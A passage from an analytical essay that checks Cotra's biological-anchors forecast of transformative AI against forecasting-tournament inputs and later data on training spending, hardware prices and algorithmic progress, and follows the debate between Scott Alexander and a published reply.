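| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Spending makes the largest difference. On Cotra's trend and ceiling, the most willing spender pays about $470 billion for a run in 2050, roughly 1,500 times the superforecasters' figure. The hardware gap in 2050 is only about sevenfold with her 2020 values. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, but this does little to offset the gaps in spending and hardware. When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, to allow for the difference between image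 recognition and TAI, the output hardly changed.

The aggressive row combines the participants' 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic progress with their 5th percentile for hardware prices, and the conservative row uses the opposite percentiles. Hadshar treats the two rows as a 90% confidence interval, but the interval covers more than 90% unless errors in the three forecasts always occur together. If the errors were independent, the chance that all three values would be more aggressive than those in the aggressive row would be about one in 8,000.

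The experts' forecasts were usually closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but the two groups' median inputs gave similar dates. The experts' most aggressive inputs gave a 51% probability of transformative AI by 2050, the only case in which the tournament's numbers produced a higher probability than Cotra's. Only five or six of the experts who answered specialised in AI, so Hadshar used the whole group, including people who worked on nuclear weapons, biosecurity and climate change.

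### Why the match is loose

Each of the three questions differed slightly from the one Cotra had tried to answer. Participants had to give a chip's retail price on release, whereas her 2022 figure allows for the discounts that large companies get. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the gap between the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and Cotra's 3.8 × 10^18. But the gap is a factor of 5.4, and a discount of two to three times accounts for only about half of it on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's 2020 trend gives 3 × 10^17 for 2024, so the superforecasters were more optimistic than that earlier trend.

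The question about algorithmic progress covered one narrow task until 2030, so Hadshar had to extend the answer to 2100 and apply it to every anchor. Some participants expected slow progress on ImageNet only because nobody was submitting new entries to the table that would be used to settle the question.

The quality of the forecasts also varied. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty hardware data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices worse than those already available. Teams forecasting spending argued that the cost of the largest runs had stayed around $10 million, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla.

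The superforecasters themselves thought TAI much less likely than the 2090 median implies. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. The survey defined TAI as world output in one year exceeding the previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters also gave a 3% probability of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent with their higher probability for 2070. Both answers are far below 35%, so most of them evidently rejected Cotra's training requirement, her framework or both. No tournament question covered the requirement.

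Kokotajlo considered that omission decisive. He called the requirement the most subjective and most important input, and said that a reasonable distribution for it could give a median date of about 2030 with all Cotra's other inputs unchanged. With her trends, the median requirement would have to be about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, more than five orders of magnitude below hers. Hadshar agreed that the requirement is important and that the trends hardly matter given Kokotajlo's view of it, but she pointed out that they move the median date by 40 years for someone who accepts Cotra's requirement. Another commenter thought the superforecasters' trends would noticeably delay Kokotajlo's timeline too, because they included almost no growth in spending.

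### Spending and hardware up to 2025

The superforecasters' spending forecast for 2024 was already too low when Hadshar published the comparison in July 2023, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train in 2022. Cotra's early figures were too high for the known runs. She had thought it likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million and GPT-4 came later. Unpublished runs could have cost more, so these comparisons don't quite refute her. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she said a $1 billion run by 2025 looked a little less likely.

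Cotra's forecast for the size of the largest training run was very good. Her figures of $1 billion and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar imply a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 4,000 times the size of AlphaStar's run of about 10^23 FLOP. That is within 25% of Epoch AI's largest published estimate as of September 2025, which was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

Whether the price and spending inputs were each right depends on which compute price one compares them with. The table below shows what a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost at four prices for 2025.

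| Source of the price | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 template | 4 × 10^17 | $1.25 billion |
| GPT-4's estimated cost, with a 2.5-year doubling time after 2022 | 9 × 10^17 | $540 million |
| Cotra's 2022 correction | 3.8 × 10^18 | $130 million |
| Epoch AI's 2023 figure for the best chip, extended to 2025 by Hadshar | 6 × 10^18 | $84 million |

The last two rows suggest that Cotra overestimated spending by about a factor of ten and underestimated computation per dollar by about the same factor. The GPT-4 row suggests that each estimate was wrong by only about a factor of two.

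The GPT-4 row is more reliable because it uses the cost of a real run. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* includes an AI-generated summary of Epoch AI's estimates, which puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing this by $50 million gives 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2022. At the chip figure of 4.2 × 10^18, the same $50 million would have bought about ten times the computation GPT-4 used. The chip figure is the best available price-performance, but a company also pays for networking and power and gets only part of a chip's peak speed. On this evidence, the two errors did offset each other, but both were small, and Cotra's 2022 correction to the hardware price went too far.

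Cotra's growth rate for hardware also looks better than the tournament's. Epoch AI's data on chips released up to 2021 agreed with her rate, and Epoch considered a doubling time above three years implausible. The superforecasters' doubling time of 4.1 years would require a marked slowdown, and Epoch's data end too early to show whether one has begun.

In 2023, Hadshar chose $650 million for the largest training run of 2025, a three-year doubling time for spending, and algorithmic halving times about 35% shorter than Cotra's. With these inputs, the model gave a probability of about 53% for transformative AI by 2050. She didn't adopt that as her timeline, because she hadn't formed a view of the training requirement.

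### Algorithmic progress and its ceilings

Cotra's largest measurable error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed that the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve every two to three years, which means algorithms become 1.3 to 1.4 times as efficient each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a yearly gain of about three times, and in December 2025 Epoch AI estimated about six times, with wide uncertainty. Kokotajlo had already pointed Hadshar to a 2022 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu that found a halving time of nine months for image recognition.

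| Estimate | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Superforecasters | 1.6 years | 1.5 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 8 months | 3 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Under 5 months | 6 |

Even Hernandez and Brown's original figure, before Cotra lengthened it, would have been much too slow.

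Correcting the rate alone has little effect on her forecast, because faster progress just reaches the spreadsheet's ceilings sooner. The simplified model used for the earlier estimates gives these changes.

| Change to Cotra's 2020 settings | Median moves earlier by |
|---|---|
| Threefold progress a year, with her ceilings | About 1 year |
| Her rates, with no ceilings on algorithmic progress | About 3 years |
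| Threefold progress a year, with no ceilings | About 15 years |

The same evidence suggests that the ceilings on algorithmic progress are too low. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020, it would reach 100 times its starting level by 2024, the most Cotra allows before 2100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. It would reach the thousandfold limit for the genome and medium-horizon anchors in 2026. A user who updates the rate therefore has to raise the ceilings too, or the spreadsheet will discard most of the progress that researchers have already measured.

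Measured progress may not be the right input. The later estimates mostly concern existing language models, and some improvements save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured gain may come from growth in the size of runs. Cotra's worry that savings on existing tasks might not carry over to a transformative model also applies, though a great deal of the measured progress would have to fail to carry over to justify her original rate.

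### Alexander's retrospective

In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander blamed the algorithmic progress input for the late median. He compared the 30% annual progress in Cotra's forecast with 200% in the later data. He judged her forecasts of spending and hardware prices "pretty close", and attributed the error to her reliance on progress in matching AlexNet's performance. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2020, and later research found that apparent progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

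Alexander took his numbers from John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, which uses Epoch AI's data. He writes that effective computation was expected to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year but actually grew by a factor of 10.7, with computation growing 3.6 times and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. With the newer data, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander concludes that correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. In her spreadsheet, that correction has this effect only if the user also removes the ceilings.

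The figure of 3.6 for expected growth is hard to reconcile with Cotra's files. Her forecast has the computation used in the largest run growing by a factor of about 5.3 a year until 2025, or about seven with algorithmic progress included. After 2025, spending slows and effective computation grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, by Crox, also gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model, and about 12 for the updated one. So up to 2025, Cotra's error came almost entirely from algorithms. If actual computation keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, the slower spending she forecast will soon be a second large error, and by 2030 her largest run will be about 25 times too small.

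Alexander also lists the length of training runs as a factor that Cotra ignored. But in her spreadsheet a longer run costs more, so the spending input already accounts for its length.

He thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered and let readers change them, but her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as what he considered the current median. He credits Hobbhahn with noticing that using single values for the trends made the model overconfident.

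### The reply, and the dispute about method

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* blames the training requirement instead. The reply argues that estimating how much computation AGI (artificial general intelligence) needs was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong, but it offers no corrected figure. To show that the requirement can matter more than the trends, it notes that Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate.

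This disagreement is difficult to settle because the formula divides the requirement by the gain from algorithms, so a requirement 100 times lower has the same effect on a given year as algorithms 100 times better. Data can show that Cotra's algorithmic trend was too slow, but not that her requirement was right. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the requirement from scaling laws instead of biology, gives a median of 2036 with its default inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The model also uses different trends, so its earlier date doesn't show whether the requirement or the trends made more difference.

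Recent training runs provide a weak test of the anchors. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about 12 times the lifetime anchor's median, so the absence of TAI counts somewhat against that anchor. It is only about an eightieth of the short-horizon median. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year from 2025, it will reach the short-horizon median in 2027 and the medium-horizon median in 2030. Alexander's explanation is at least sufficient, since Cotra's central anchor gives 2030 without any change to her requirement.

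Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already been ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. He relies on METR's measurements, which compare AI systems with people on tasks of different lengths. But Cotra's effective horizon concerns feedback during training, not the length of a task. A model trained mostly on short horizons might still complete long tasks, as the short-horizon anchor predicts.

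The two sides also disagree about what an implausible anchor shows. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, leaving a sensible estimate in the middle. The reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens sharing their technology. Even if the extremes cancel out, a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, where most of the computation comes from nematodes, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved.

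Dropping the evolution anchor and rescaling the other weights moves the median only two to three years earlier in the simplified model, so the objection has little effect on the forecast. The reply's main point, however, is about the process that generated the anchors. According to the reply, rough estimates work when each step is wrong by a factor of about two, since five such errors typically combine to a factor of less than five. But one badly mistaken step can ruin the result, and averaging several methods doesn't help if the same faulty reasoning produced them all. This is a good argument against trusting the spread of the anchors as a measure of uncertainty. It is a much weaker argument for rejecting the trends, which turned out to be measurable and, for hardware and spending, roughly right.

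Alexander's account of recent AI history also differs from the reply's. Alexander sees steady progress in effective computation, with one interruption around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering. He doubts that this was the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected. According to the reply, it was such a paradigm, and it explains much of the recent acceleration. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had differed by a factor of about 100.

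One commenter answered that computation at the time of use soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training. The largest training runs also kept growing, even though GPT-5's was comparatively small. Grok 4's was about 25 times the size of GPT-4's. But the reply is right about a real gap in the spreadsheet, which measures computation only by the size of the training run and has no input for a model that improves by spending longer on each answer.

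David Schneider-Joseph criticized the requirement on different grounds in a comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had based her penalty for human designs on comparisons such as the one between dialysis machines and kidneys. Most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020, and he argued that they would have led to a similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

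If he is right, the requirement has no firm starting year, yet the spreadsheet counts algorithmic progress from 2020. When algorithmic efficiency triples each year, moving the starting year by five years changes the requirement by a factor of about 240, equal to about six years of progress at Cotra's rates after 2025. Correcting the algorithmic trend to a faster rate therefore makes the choice of starting year, a weak point in the conversion from brains to models, more important.

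### Cotra's later view and the yearly probabilities

Cotra's timelines shortened again after 2022. In a later exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, she said her dates were close to his but slightly later. A commenter worked out that this put her 25th percentile at 2028 and her median at 2031 or 2032. The commenter then looked up the same years in the 2020 model to measure the change.

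| Year | 2020 model: training is affordable | Cotra's later probability for Greenblatt's milestone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5.23% | 25% | 4.8 |
| 2031 | 9.13% | 50%, if the median is 2031 | 5.5 |
| 2032 | 10.64% | 50%, if the median is 2032 | 4.7 |

The commenter summarised this as a fivefold change. In odds, the measure Cotra used for her 2022 revision, the change is six- to tenfold. This comparison requires the yearly output, because the shift in the median from 2052 to 2031 or 2032 doesn't show how likely she had considered the early 2030s.

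But the columns describe different events. The 2020 figures are for a training run being affordable, not for TAI having been built. If training one large model is the only route to TAI, the probability of TAI by the same year should be lower, which would make her change of view larger than fivefold. Cheaper routes to TAI would raise that probability and make the change smaller.

Greenblatt's milestone was also substantially weaker than TAI as Cotra defined it in 2020, so the comparison overstates the change. One participant thought the stronger definition would add about two years to the median. Adding two years to both of Cotra's later dates lowers the ratios to between three and four. The commenter therefore described the fivefold figure as a way to bound the change, not a precise measurement.

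Another participant, a friend of Cotra's, used the yearly values to argue that critics were exaggerating her error. She had given a 15% probability to TAI by 2036, with perhaps 10 percentage points of that after 2025. He guessed that people with short timelines might have given that later period 40%. If TAI does arrive then, they will have assigned four times as much probability to the right outcome, an advantage of two bits on a logarithmic score. That advantage is real, but much smaller than a comparison of their medians would suggest.
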